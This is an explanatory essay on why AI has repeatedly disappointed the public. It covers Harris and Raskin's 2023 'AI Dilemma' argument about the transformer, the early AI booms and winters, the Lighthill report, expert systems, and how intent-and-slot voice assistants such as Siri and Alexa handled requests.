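# Why AI has often disappointed the public, and whether the current wave is different

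## The complaint about AI and the argument that it is out of date

On 9 March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma* to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco. They played a recording in which someone asks Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, for a timer of nine hours and fifty minutes, and Siri starts playing the Beatles. Harris said the clip showed everybody's experience of artificial intelligence (AI), "or at least AI in the past". Later he said that voice transcription fails, that AI never quite seems to be getting anywhere, and that "we've always been promised, oh, AI's going to take off". People therefore conclude that they have little to fear. Harris and Raskin thought this was a mistake, because the technology called AI in 2023 was different from the technology that had disappointed people.

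AI is the attempt to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, and researchers have been at it since the 1950s. Siri itself began as a promise. MIT Technology Review's *TR10* (2009) introduced its founders, Adam Cheyer, Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber, and traced their product to "highly ambitious" AI research with military funding. (Harris believed that Gruber was in the room when he played the clip.)

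The two speakers, Harris and Raskin, are co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology and were behind *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. Raskin had also worked since 2017 on a project that uses AI to decode animal communication, so he knew the tools. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the podcast version of the talk, they took their slides to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. They wanted the new systems to be released to the public more slowly, which Harris said did not mean stopping research. He compared it to testing a drug or an aeroplane before the public gets it, and he wanted the makers to carry the burden of proof.

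The Siri clip matters to that campaign because people who think AI cannot set a timer are unlikely to call for slowing it down. Harris and Raskin therefore had a reason to present AI as fast-moving, and companies that sell AI have a different reason to do so. These motives do not make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to check each step of it.

### The terms

A neural network is a program whose output is determined by many numerical weights rather than by written rules. To build one that recognises cats, engineers feed in a photograph as a list of numbers, which the network multiplies by its weights and adds up to produce an answer. They measure how wrong the answer is and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with many other photographs. The weights are also called parameters, and their number is the usual measure of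 a network's size. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, each working on the output of the layer before. It has dominated AI since about 2012.

The transformer is a neural network design from 2017 that most large AI models now use. It works on a sequence of tokens, which are small units of data. For each token, the network computes how much each of the others should count, mixes in information from them accordingly, and repeats this layer after layer. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that this process is nearly the same for text, images and sound, and that mainly the preparation differs. To make tokens, software cuts text into fragments of words and images into patches. It turns sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is over time, and cuts that into patches too.

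A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token. Given "set a timer for ten", a good one assigns a high probability to "minutes". Developers then usually train it further so that it answers questions and carries out tasks instead of just continuing a text. GPT-3, the system that Harris and Raskin had most in mind, is a language model and a transformer.

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest in AI fall after promises are not met. The phrase was already in use at a 1984 conference panel, reproduced in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, described to the panel a worst case in which the big American and Japanese government programmes come to nothing, every start-up fails, money dries up, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He did not think this likely,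 "nor even a milder version of it".

### The unification argument

Harris and Raskin made their case in conversation and never numbered its steps. In order, they run like this:

1. AI used to consist of separate fields with separate methods.
2. Since 2017 those fields have come to share one design, the transformer.
3. An advance in one field is therefore an advance in all of them.
4. Progress is therefore faster than it was when each field worked alone.
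5. So experience with Siri is a poor guide to what AI will do next.

Raskin recalled that when he was a student, computer vision, speech recognition and image generation had different textbooks and different buildings, and people in one field could not really read papers from another. Harris roughly estimated that each field used to make its own gains of two or three per cent, whereas now "everyone's contributing to one curve". Raskin attributed the change to the transformer, which he said can treat almost anything as a language, including images, sounds, brain scans and DNA.

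The papers these fields published can confirm or refute the claim that the fields were once separate and later came to share a design. Andrej Karpathy made the same claim fifteen months before Harris and Raskin's talk. In *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible* (2021), he wrote that vision, speech and language research had been completely separate when he started about a decade earlier, and that their network designs were starting to look identical. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company that made GPT-3, and then ran AI at the carmaker Tesla. Raskin's version is close to Karpathy's. Both men say that a transformer takes about 200 lines of code, and both use the phrase "copy paste" to describe how improvements spread.

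The two versions differ on timing, though. Karpathy dated the convergence to the "approx. last two years", so roughly 2019 to 2021, whereas the transformer appeared in 2017. Raskin partly conceded this gap when he said that the new engine "slept" for around three years. Some of the sharing is also older than the transformer. *Computer Audition* (2024) traces it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers trained a network on ImageNet, then used it as the starting point for another task. Harris and Raskin make the change look too abrupt, even if they have its direction right.

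Karpathy also made a more careful claim about the consequences. He wrote that "most improvements and ideas" could move quickly across AI, while Raskin said that any advance in one part became an advance in every part. A single counterexample would disprove Raskin's claim but not Karpathy's. If speech researchers find a better way to train a transformer, vision researchers can copy the method. But a trained model does not gain another model's skills just because the two share a design. Experimenters can test this step of the argument directly by measuring transfer, meaning improvement on one task that comes from training or methods for another.

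A shared design also spreads faults. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) calls the reliance of many applications on a few large models "homogenization". It argues that an improvement in such a model can immediately benefit all of language processing, but that every system built on the model may inherit the same biases. This argument covers only language processing, and the paper presents one set of tools for all kinds of data as a possible future. Five years later, *The Giant Hippocampus* treats the common design across text, images and sound as a fact, and warns of common blind spots. If the transformer has a limit that more data and computation cannot overcome, every field that uses it will meet that limit.

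This is one reason why pooled effort does not necessarily lead to faster progress. Another is that the remaining problems may be harder than the ones already solved. Test scores from before and after the merger could show whether progress sped up, but not how much of any acceleration came from the merger and how much from the money and computing power that arrived in the same years. Raskin himself allowed that progress could stall: "It might tap out. There could be an AI winter." In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

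Karpathy saw the fields merge from the inside and said so early, in his thread of 2021, but he did not take the merger as grounds for the most excited forecasts. In October 2025, he said that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) was moving significantly slower than the hype suggested (Fortune, 2025). This does not contradict his thread, because progress may be slower than the hype and still faster than before.

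The last step in Harris's argument is that Siri's failures are irrelevant because the technology has changed. Harris is right that they are weak evidence about language models, since Siri in those years sorted each request into one of a set of predefined commands, and a language model works differently. But a person whose phone played the Beatles when asked for a timer also learned something about the people who said the assistant would be good, and newer technology doesn't improve their record. Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* makes this complaint about the people promoting AI. It accuses the AI researchers of the Cold War of winning funds with huge claims and little empirical support, and today's AI boosters of doing the same in pursuit of market valuations.

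The engine had also changed before 2017. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had lived through perhaps two or three "seismic shifts" in which the whole field suddenly looked different, and that he expected more. If the engine changes every few years, then "this time the engine is different" was also true on some earlier occasions, and what matters is how the promises made on those occasions turned out. The forecasts of the deep learning decade are evidence on that question, and the performance of Siri and its rivals after their makers added language models is more direct evidence.

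Personal experience of the new systems can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues call the systems' abilities "jagged" because leading models reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Somebody who tries one task has sampled very little of what the system can do, whether the system fails or amazes them.

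### Two meanings of "take off"

Harris was speaking loosely when he said that people had always heard that AI was going to take off. He meant that AI would suddenly become useful everywhere. Earlier in the same talk, Raskin had defined "take-off" in the stricter sense AI researchers use, in which AI becomes smarter than humans across a broad range of things and begins to improve itself. Raskin called this "a significant and real concern" but said it was not what they were there to talk about.

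Evidence for one sense of takeoff is not evidence for the other. A voice assistant that reliably sets the right timer would be a small piece of takeoff in the loose sense, but it would show nothing about self-improving machines. The fact that no AI has escaped its makers' control does not refute Harris, who did not predict such an escape there.

Raskin does not keep the two quite as far apart as he promised. He later said that the new models could "make themselves stronger". His examples were a model that wrote its own training text, kept whatever raised its test score and trained on that, and another that made a quarter of the code it worked on two and a half times faster. He added that the code work had not yet been fully applied to the model itself. These examples fit the self-improvement half of the strict definition but not the superhuman half, and people set up every step. AI companies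 have since made self-improvement an explicit aim. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) describes the team he joined the company to help launch, whose job is to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, to speed up research on how to train models like Claude.

### What the AI effect explains

Takeoff in the loose sense could be under way without most people noticing, if they stop counting each new ability as AI soon after machines acquire it. This tendency is called the AI effect. *Defining AI*, which a panel of researchers wrote in 2016 for AI100, a long-running Stanford study, describes a cycle in which AI brings a new technology into common use, people grow accustomed to it and stop considering it AI, and then they apply the name to something newer. The panel expected this cycle to continue, and expected AI to keep arriving in increments rather than "as a bolt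 from the blue".

This can seem unfair to the field, as if critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it. Bailey's *Reframing the "AI Effect"* gives an explanation that is kinder to the critics. People once thought that only a machine with general intelligence could beat the best human at chess, because humans draw on so many abilities when they play. Then IBM's Deep Blue did it, though it could only play chess. People learned from this that chess does not need general intelligence, so they were right to be less impressed than they had expected to be.

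Buyers had a similar reaction to expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have written down after questioning a specialist. Roger Schank, an AI researcher then at Yale, watched that market grow in the 1980s. Schank (1991) suspected that business people who looked inside such a program asked where the AI was. It lay in the skill of the people who had got the knowledge out of the expert, an answer that would not have impressed an investor. Schank also met people who assumed computers could already do what he was researching, and who would therefore give no credit to whoever achieved it. He told the 1984 panel that McDermott and colleagues reproduce that when he explained his research to strangers, they would say, "You mean computers can't do that already?"

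So the AI effect makes the field's record look worse than it is, because people stop counting successes once they are used to them, but it doesn't explain the failures. Voice assistants are an example of both. Turning speech into text was once a hard research problem, and phone owners now take it for granted, except when it goes wrong. But the assistants disappointed them by doing something other than what they asked, such as playing music when they wanted a timer.

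The AI effect also doesn't explain the complaints of AI's own founders, who knew which successes were theirs. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports on a panel at MIT where several of them harshly judged the progress of the previous few decades. Marvin Minsky, who had worked on neural networks in the 1950s, pointed out that no robot could go in and fix the Japanese nuclear reactors that had failed that spring. Schank had been just as blunt about himself at the 1984 panel. He said a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, and he had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. The ten years were now up, he said, and he had not done it, and fifty might not be enough.

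## The first two booms, 1956 to 1993

Like Schank after him, Herbert Simon gave himself ten years. On 14 November 1957, he told a banquet in Pittsburgh what computers would achieve by 1967. His audience were operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan such things as factory schedules. Simon had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, who had worked with him on a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Artificial intelligence was hardly a field yet. Its name dated from 1955, and about ten people had met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to start the work.

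Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the speech, and a blog post, Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), reprints its predictions. Within ten years:

1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
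3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements".

The first two predictions are the easiest to check, and both had failed by 1967. No computer beat the reigning chess champion in a match until Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The other two are too vague to check. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957, and Simon had heard from one competent judge that the results were interesting. Many psychological theories consist of qualitative statements anyway, so it is hard to say whether the fourth prediction came true.

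Simon admitted in the speech that he had very few working programs. Besides his own, one had learned to tell a letter O from a letter A, and another played a fair game of draughts. From these he predicted that machines would handle every kind of problem the human mind does. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, quotes an even more sweeping forecast from 1960, in which Simon wrote that machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years".

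Marvin Minsky of MIT set a vaguer deadline in 1967, when he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, according to *The Lighthill Report 1973*, an unsigned online history. On most readings, that generation ended in the 1990s. Critics also quote a forecast of three to eight years that Life magazine attributed to him in 1970, but Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

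### The perceptron

Simon and Newell wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, instead built a machine that learned from examples. His perceptron was an early neural network. A crude 400-pixel camera fed signals through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

On 13 July 1958 the New York Times announced the perceptron under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" (Smithsonian magazine, *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison Was a Woman*). Rosenblatt (1958) encouraged the excitement himself, telling readers in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* that they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The machine he built sorted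 simple images and needed training on sample data to do so.

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a single layer of weights greatly limits the patterns a perceptron can recognise. Suppose a machine must answer yes when exactly one of two lamps is on. It adds a weight *a* if the first lamp is on and a weight *b* if the second is on, and it answers yes if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. When both lamps are off the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be less than 0. When one lamp is on the answer must be yes, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the machine wrongly answers yes when both lamps are on. More training does not help, because no weights give the right answer in every case.

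Extra layers of weights remove this limit, but in the 1960s nobody knew how to train them, and AI researchers largely gave up on neural networks. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 AI textbook. Rosenblatt was wrong about what his machine would do, and it was the most publicised failure of the first boom. But Rich was also wrong to treat the approach as finished. Rosenblatt's machine was an early version of the technology Harris and Raskin were talking about, since today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

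### Machine translation

The American military and the CIA paid for research on machine translation because they wanted to read Russian documents quickly. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words, and its makers had picked the 49 sentences it translated.

Ordinary text is much harder, partly because grammar and a dictionary are not enough to determine what a sentence means. Linguists used to illustrate this with two sentences credited to Anthony Oettinger: "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". In the first, "flies" is a verb. In the second, it is part of the noun "fruit flies", and "like" is the verb. Readers get this right because they know there are fruit flies but no time flies. A translation program would need that fact too, along with countless others like it, and nobody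 had a way to supply them all.

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel backed by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding for it then largely ended. In a popular but apocryphal story from this period, a program translates "the spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back, and produces "the vodka is good but the meat is rotten".

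### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The Council printed it with comments by other scientists, so the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains both his attack on the field and some replies.

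Lighthill approved of automating practical tasks and using computers to model the brain. He objected to the research meant to connect the two, which he called building robots. By this he meant making machines or programs that mimic human abilities in a small play world, such as a chessboard or a table with coloured blocks. The best known of these programs was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. A user could ask it in English whether any block was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing underneath it, and get the right answer. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even with blocks.

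Lighthill wrote that researchers had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes, but that no part of it had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by trying out sequences of steps has vastly more sequences to try as the problem gets longer. If it can choose among ten steps at every point, there are 100 sequences of two steps and ten billion sequences of ten steps. A computer that checks a million sequences a second needs just under three hours to check all the ten-step sequences, about 32 years for fifteen steps, and about three million years for twenty. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time.

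Faster hardware would therefore not be enough for programs that searched blindly. They needed heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring most of the possibilities. Lighthill observed that people had to supply these from their own experience of each kind of problem, which was discouraging for anyone who hoped for a general method. Respected scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with a human range of knowledge, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Lighthill thought it wise to compare earlier predictions with performance before trusting new ones. Fifty years later, Harris and Raskin argued that this comparison was no longer useful.

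John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the field's founders, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. His main complaint was that Lighthill had left out AI's purpose, which was to study problem solving in its own right, whether a brain or a machine does it. But he conceded that the field was full of papers announcing that a computer had done something for the first time without properly explaining how. He also wrote that people occasionally think of a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once people have given it the relevant knowledge. Faith in two of these schemes had led to published predictions with dates, and the predictions had failed. McCarthy expected more such schemes and thought that one would most likely prove adequate in the end. The transformer may be that scheme, although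 it gets its knowledge from data rather than from people who write it in.

A later introduction to the *Lighthill Report* describes the result in Britain as a massive loss of confidence in AI among academics and the Council, which lasted almost a decade. Edinburgh had the country's most important AI research, and Williams (2024) records that by 1979 its AI department was down to four academics.

Lighthill may have been less independent than he appeared. Agar's *What is science for* (2020) showed that the Council had steered him in advance, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong. Haigh writes that the Council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If so, the British cuts are poor evidence of how badly AI was doing. The failed predictions are better evidence, because McCarthy conceded them while defending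 the field.

### Expert systems

By the late 1970s many AI researchers had concluded that their programs needed knowledge more than cleverer reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had an example in Dendral, a program that worked out the possible structures of a chemical compound from laboratory measurements. Even Lighthill had praised it, and had credited its success to the detailed chemistry its makers had built in. Feigenbaum and his students turned this into a general method for building expert systems. An engineer wrote down a specialist's rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rule that caused it, and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a very good professional.

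Three invented rules for a computer manufacturer are enough to show how such a program works:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If the order includes a controller but no cabinet with room for it, add a cabinet.
3. If the order includes two cabinets but only one power supply, add a power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive, but the cabinet is already full. The program compares the order with the "if" half of each rule. Only rule 1 matches, so the program adds a controller and goes through the rules again. This time rule 2 matches, and on the next pass rule 3 does. Then no rule matches and the program stops, having added three parts the customer didn't order. An engineer who wonders why there is a second power supply can trace the rules backwards to find out, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network.

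Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, used a real system of this kind called XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it (he is not the Drew McDermott who imagined the AI winter). XCON turned a customer's requirements for one of DEC's VAX computers into instructions for what the factory should assemble, and its first release had 480 rules. According to textbooks and magazines, it removed the need for a long review and cut delivery times by months. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, a figure that Haigh treats as a boast. Other accounts give $40 million as the total over six years, so the value of the second boom's most famous success is very uncertain.

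The three rules also show what went wrong. If the manufacturer brings out a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 still adds a separate controller, which leads rule 2 to add a cabinet and rule 3 to add a power supply. A human clerk would probably notice the mistake, but the program contains no information about what a controller is for, so the customer gets a bigger computer than necessary. Somebody has to add an exception to rule 1, check that it does not disrupt the other rules, and do something similar for the next new product. Engineers call such a system brittle because it works in the situations its rules describe but can fail absurdly just outside them.

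The knowledge in one expert system was also of no use in another. Feigenbaum's group took the reasoning part out of Mycin, their program for diagnosing blood infections, and released it as an empty shell called Emycin. A bank could have used the shell, but it would have had to interview its own loan officers and write its own rules, because facts about bacteria don't help anyone judge a borrower. Each new expert system therefore took about as much work as the last. Raskin said that with the transformer, an advance in one part of AI is an advance in every part. So far as this is true, the contrast with expert systems supports his argument.

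Companies that bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal systems and their rules. This may have been a good bargain for DEC, because 59 salaries come to much less than $40 million a year. Few other companies could afford such a staff, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas and were sold by start-ups with university connections. But databases became standard equipment for businesses everywhere, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful companies by selling them. Academic hype therefore did not by itself stop a technology from lasting, and customers kept the systems they were able to run.

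The researcher Doug Lenat tried to overcome brittleness by giving a program a huge store of everyday knowledge. He thought that a program with enough of it would be able to read books and learn the rest for itself, and he estimated that writing it down would take about 2,000 person-years. His project, Cyc, started in 1983 with the backing of an American industrial consortium and now has some 30 million rules. It did not achieve what Lenat hoped, partly because his team could not make such a large body of knowledge consistent.

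### Japan's project and the end of Lisp machines

Much of the money in the second boom came from governments afraid of falling behind. Japan's Fifth Generation project was meant to produce, by 1992, a new kind of computer that people could talk to in ordinary language. The Japanese government is estimated to have spent about $400 million on it over the decade. Feigenbaum campaigned to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" in response. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving military vehicle as a test case. Britain set up the Alvey programme, which restored public funding for AI ten years after the Lighthill report.

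DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, although its work on speech recognition had gone well. The Fifth Generation project ended in the 1990s without reaching its original goals. McCarthy (1990) had already explained that it might miss them because some of the goals for 1992 needed new ideas in AI, which no amount of money could guarantee by a set date. The same could be said of Simon's predictions of a theorem and a chess champion.

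The market for Lisp machines collapsed because cheaper general-purpose workstations, from companies such as Sun Microsystems, had caught up with them by 1987. Lisp was the programming language that most American AI researchers used, and it ran slowly on the computers of the 1970s. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and LMI, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. The blog lemonodor (2007) reproduces an account by a former Symbolics employee, who recalled that the company kept believing its own "dogma" after it had stopped being true, and that colleagues treated doubters as people who didn't get it. In the same post, the programmer Paul Graham confirms that Lisp ran as fast on a Sun as on a Symbolics machine, and adds that makers of other special-purpose computers also went under. Customers who switched to a Sun could keep writing the same AI programs, so the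 hardware business had failed, not the programs.

### Why the money stopped

The usual explanation of the AI winters is that researchers promised too much, failed, and lost their funding. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, compares the 1980s boom with the dot-com bubble because unrealistic expectations drove both. The rival explanation is that funding politics and cheap hardware did at least as much damage. If this is right, people can prevent a winter. The computer scientist James Hendler held this view, and wrote in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008) that another winter was not coming, provided that the field acted in time.

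Good evidence supports the political explanation for the 1970s. In 1973, Congress prohibited DARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose. Legislators were worried about the military's influence on universities after Vietnam, and the change affected many fields besides AI. Haigh doubts that there was a general winter in those years. The main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, to 3,500 five years later. He suggests that the cuts affected the famous laboratories most, and that their members later wrote the memoirs. McCarthy also thought in 1990 that Lighthill had done little harm outside Britain. Machine translation is the exception, because its sponsors stopped paying after a committee looked at the results.

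The winter that began in the late 1980s is harder to blame on outside events. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Cheap workstations explain the failure of the Lisp machine companies, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts explain some of DARPA's retreat. But neither explains why companies stopped buying expert systems, which also ran on cheap workstations. Companies stopped buying them because their rules were expensive to maintain.

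The two explanations are also connected. Early AI produced little that anyone could sell, so its laboratories depended on a few rich sponsors, and Haigh points out that they had to persuade those sponsors that spectacular success was close. Dependence on government money thus encouraged promises that later made the funding easy to cut. Under either explanation, a winter reflects funders' decisions, so the forecasts themselves are a better guide to how far people should trust predictions about AI. Simon's had failed years before the cuts of 1973. Statistical studies have examined many such forecasts, but these cases alone are enough to make a deadline from an AI researcher look doubtful.

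### The research that went on

Several groups made their most important advances while AI was out of fashion, often without calling their work AI. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's team had been working on speech recognition since the 1970s. They counted how often one word follows another in a large collection of text, and used these probabilities to guess the word whenever the sound was unclear. They did not try to write down the rules of English. IBM already had 100 million words of legal documents, which it had typed into computers while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. In the late 1980s the team applied similar statistics to translation, again with great success.

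This very early relative of the language model got around the fruit flies problem without anyone having to write down that fruit flies exist. By the end of the 1990s, home computers could take dictation using software that worked in much the same way.

Other researchers worked on reasoning with uncertain information. In 1988, Judea Pearl of the University of California published a book on networks that link beliefs to observations and revise the probability of each belief as evidence comes in. Expert systems had mostly treated statements as true or false, or had attached arbitrary confidence scores to them. Within a few years, leading researchers from very different schools of thought had accepted Pearl's approach.

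Neural networks also came back. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method for training networks with several layers, which Rosenblatt's successors had lacked. Backpropagation, as the method is called, starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. Bell Labs used it to read handwritten digits, with examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to sort letters by ZIP code automatically. Lighthill had written that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". By 1996, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, NCR was building the Bell Labs digit reader into its commercial cheque-processing machines.

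## Siri, Alexa and the first voice assistants, 2011 to 2023

Voice assistants brought speech recognition, which Jelinek's team had worked on at IBM, to people who would never have bought dictation software. On 4 October 2011, Apple (2011) announced a new iPhone with Siri, "an intelligent assistant that helps you get things done just by asking". Apple wrote that owners could speak naturally because Siri understood context. They could ask whether they would need an umbrella at the weekend and get a weather forecast, or ask for a reminder to call Mom when they got home and Siri would find Mom in the address book. Near the end of the announcement, Apple mentioned that Siri was a beta, or unfinished version. According to The Ringer (2016), Apple's head of marketing, Phil Schiller, promised that Siri would be "amazing right out of the box", but early Siri could answer accurately only about two-thirds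 of the time.

Microsoft followed in April 2014 with Cortana, named after an AI character in the Halo video games. Microsoft's launch post promised an assistant that "gets to know you, builds a relationship that you can trust" and improves over time. Cortana would carry on a natural conversation and keep a notebook of its owner's interests. The designers included the notebook because human personal assistants had told them they kept one for their bosses. *Beyond voice recognition*, by Stolcke, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, said that Cortana would grow to cover the subjects found on the web, including those that people rarely ask about.

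That November, Amazon released the Echo, a home speaker with an assistant called Alexa. Lorenzetti (2014) reported in *Forget Siri, Amazon now brings you Alexa* that it would adapt to its user's speech and preferences. When the Echo went on general sale the next summer for $179.99, Amazon (2015) described Alexa as "always getting smarter", because the software ran in Amazon's data centres rather than in the speaker. Google's assistant came last. The company's chief executive, Pichai (2016), said in *I/O* that it would be "an ongoing two-way dialogue between you and Google that understands your world".

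Unlike Simon's predictions, these promises had no deadline, so nobody could say exactly when they had failed. The companies' specific examples were mostly modest, such as Pichai's example of setting a timer for the oven, but their general phrases were much broader. A buyer could easily take "just by asking" to mean that any request would work.

### What happens to a request for a timer

The first assistants were intent-and-slot systems. An intent is a command that the makers have defined in advance, such as setting a timer. A slot is a blank in that command, such as the length of the timer. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Just ASK*, describe Amazon's version, and compare an intent to a function in a computer program and its slots to the values a programmer passes to that function. Their worked example is a horoscope, but "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes" goes through much the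 same steps:

1. **Wake word.** A small program in the speaker constantly checks the sound in the room for the word "Alexa". When it detects the word, the speaker lights up and starts sending audio to Amazon's data centres.
2. **Speech recognition.** A neural network turns the sound into the text "set a timer for ten minutes".
3. **Domain and intent.** Software assigns the text to a domain, which is a group of related commands such as clocks, music or weather. Within the clock domain it then picks one intent, SetTimer, over others such as CancelTimer.
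4. **Slot filling.** SetTimer has one slot, Duration. The software marks "ten minutes" as the part of the sentence that belongs there and converts it to 600 seconds.
5. **Call to a program.** The software sends the command SetTimer, with a duration of 600 seconds, to an ordinary program that counts down. This program needs no AI at all.
6. **Spoken reply.** The program returns a sentence such as "Ten minutes, starting now", and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

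Developers teach the software an intent by writing sample sentences with gaps, called slots. For the horoscope, these include "what will the horoscope for {Sign} be on {Date}" and simply "{Sign}". One part of the software matches these patterns exactly, so any sentence the developer anticipated will always work if the speech recogniser transcribes it correctly. A second, statistical part learns from the samples and can often handle similar wordings. If a slot is empty, the software can ask for the missing value, for example by answering "get me a cab" with "Where do you want to go?"

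Suppose the same person is cooking and asks, "Which timer should I start first if I want the rice and the fish ready together?" The speech recogniser may get every word right, but the makers have defined intents for setting, cancelling and checking timers, and none for planning a meal. The software can then apologise and say it can't help. Or it can pick the nearest intent, probably SetTimer because of the words "timer" and "start", and ask how long the timer should be, which the cook wanted it to work out.

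An engineer could fix this by writing a meal-planning intent with slots for two dishes and adding a table of cooking times. But that intent would not cover a question about three dishes or frozen fish. As with the rules of an expert system, people had to foresee each new case and add it by hand. A language model has no fixed list of permitted requests. It can answer the rice question from what it has learned about cooking, although the answer may be wrong.

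Each step also depends on the ones before it, so small error rates add up. If each of five steps succeeds 92 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five succeed only 66 per cent of the time (0.92^5). That happens to be close to The Ringer's figure for early Siri, though Siri also failed on questions it had no way to answer. When Siri played the Beatles in Harris and Raskin's clip, the recogniser may have transcribed the request wrongly, or a later step may have chosen music over clocks despite a correct transcript. The user hears the same song either way and cannot tell what to do differently.

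### Why 25,000 skills did not make Alexa more able

Amazon's engineering teams wanted voice commands faster than its language experts could write them, so the company built the Alexa Skills Kit. The kit let developers, first inside Amazon and then outside, define intents themselves and package them as "skills." Kumar and colleagues report that by November 2017 developers had released more than 25,000 skills and were adding hundreds every week.

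Each skill had its own intents, sample sentences and program on the developer's server. The horoscope skill could pick out a star sign and a date and read out a text, but this didn't help a recipe skill, which needed different intents and a different program. Skills also could not work together. Kumar and colleagues explain that once a customer had opened a skill, even Alexa's built-in abilities were unavailable until the skill ended. Someone who wanted a recipe to suit tomorrow's weather could ask one skill for recipes and Alexa for the weather, but would have to combine the two answers themselves.

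Each new skill that a developer wrote gave Alexa one more ability, but Alexa couldn't combine the skills it had. A person who can cook and read a weather forecast can choose a meal to suit the weather without being taught how. With 25,000 skills, Alexa had about 312 million possible pairs, and a developer would have had to write a new skill for each useful one.

Amazon had a sensible reason for keeping skills apart. If any skill could respond at any time, a badly made one could take over requests meant for Alexa's own functions or for another company's skill. But this separation meant customers had to enable a skill before they could use it in a single sentence, and had to remember its name. Kumar and colleagues admit that this made the interaction less natural.

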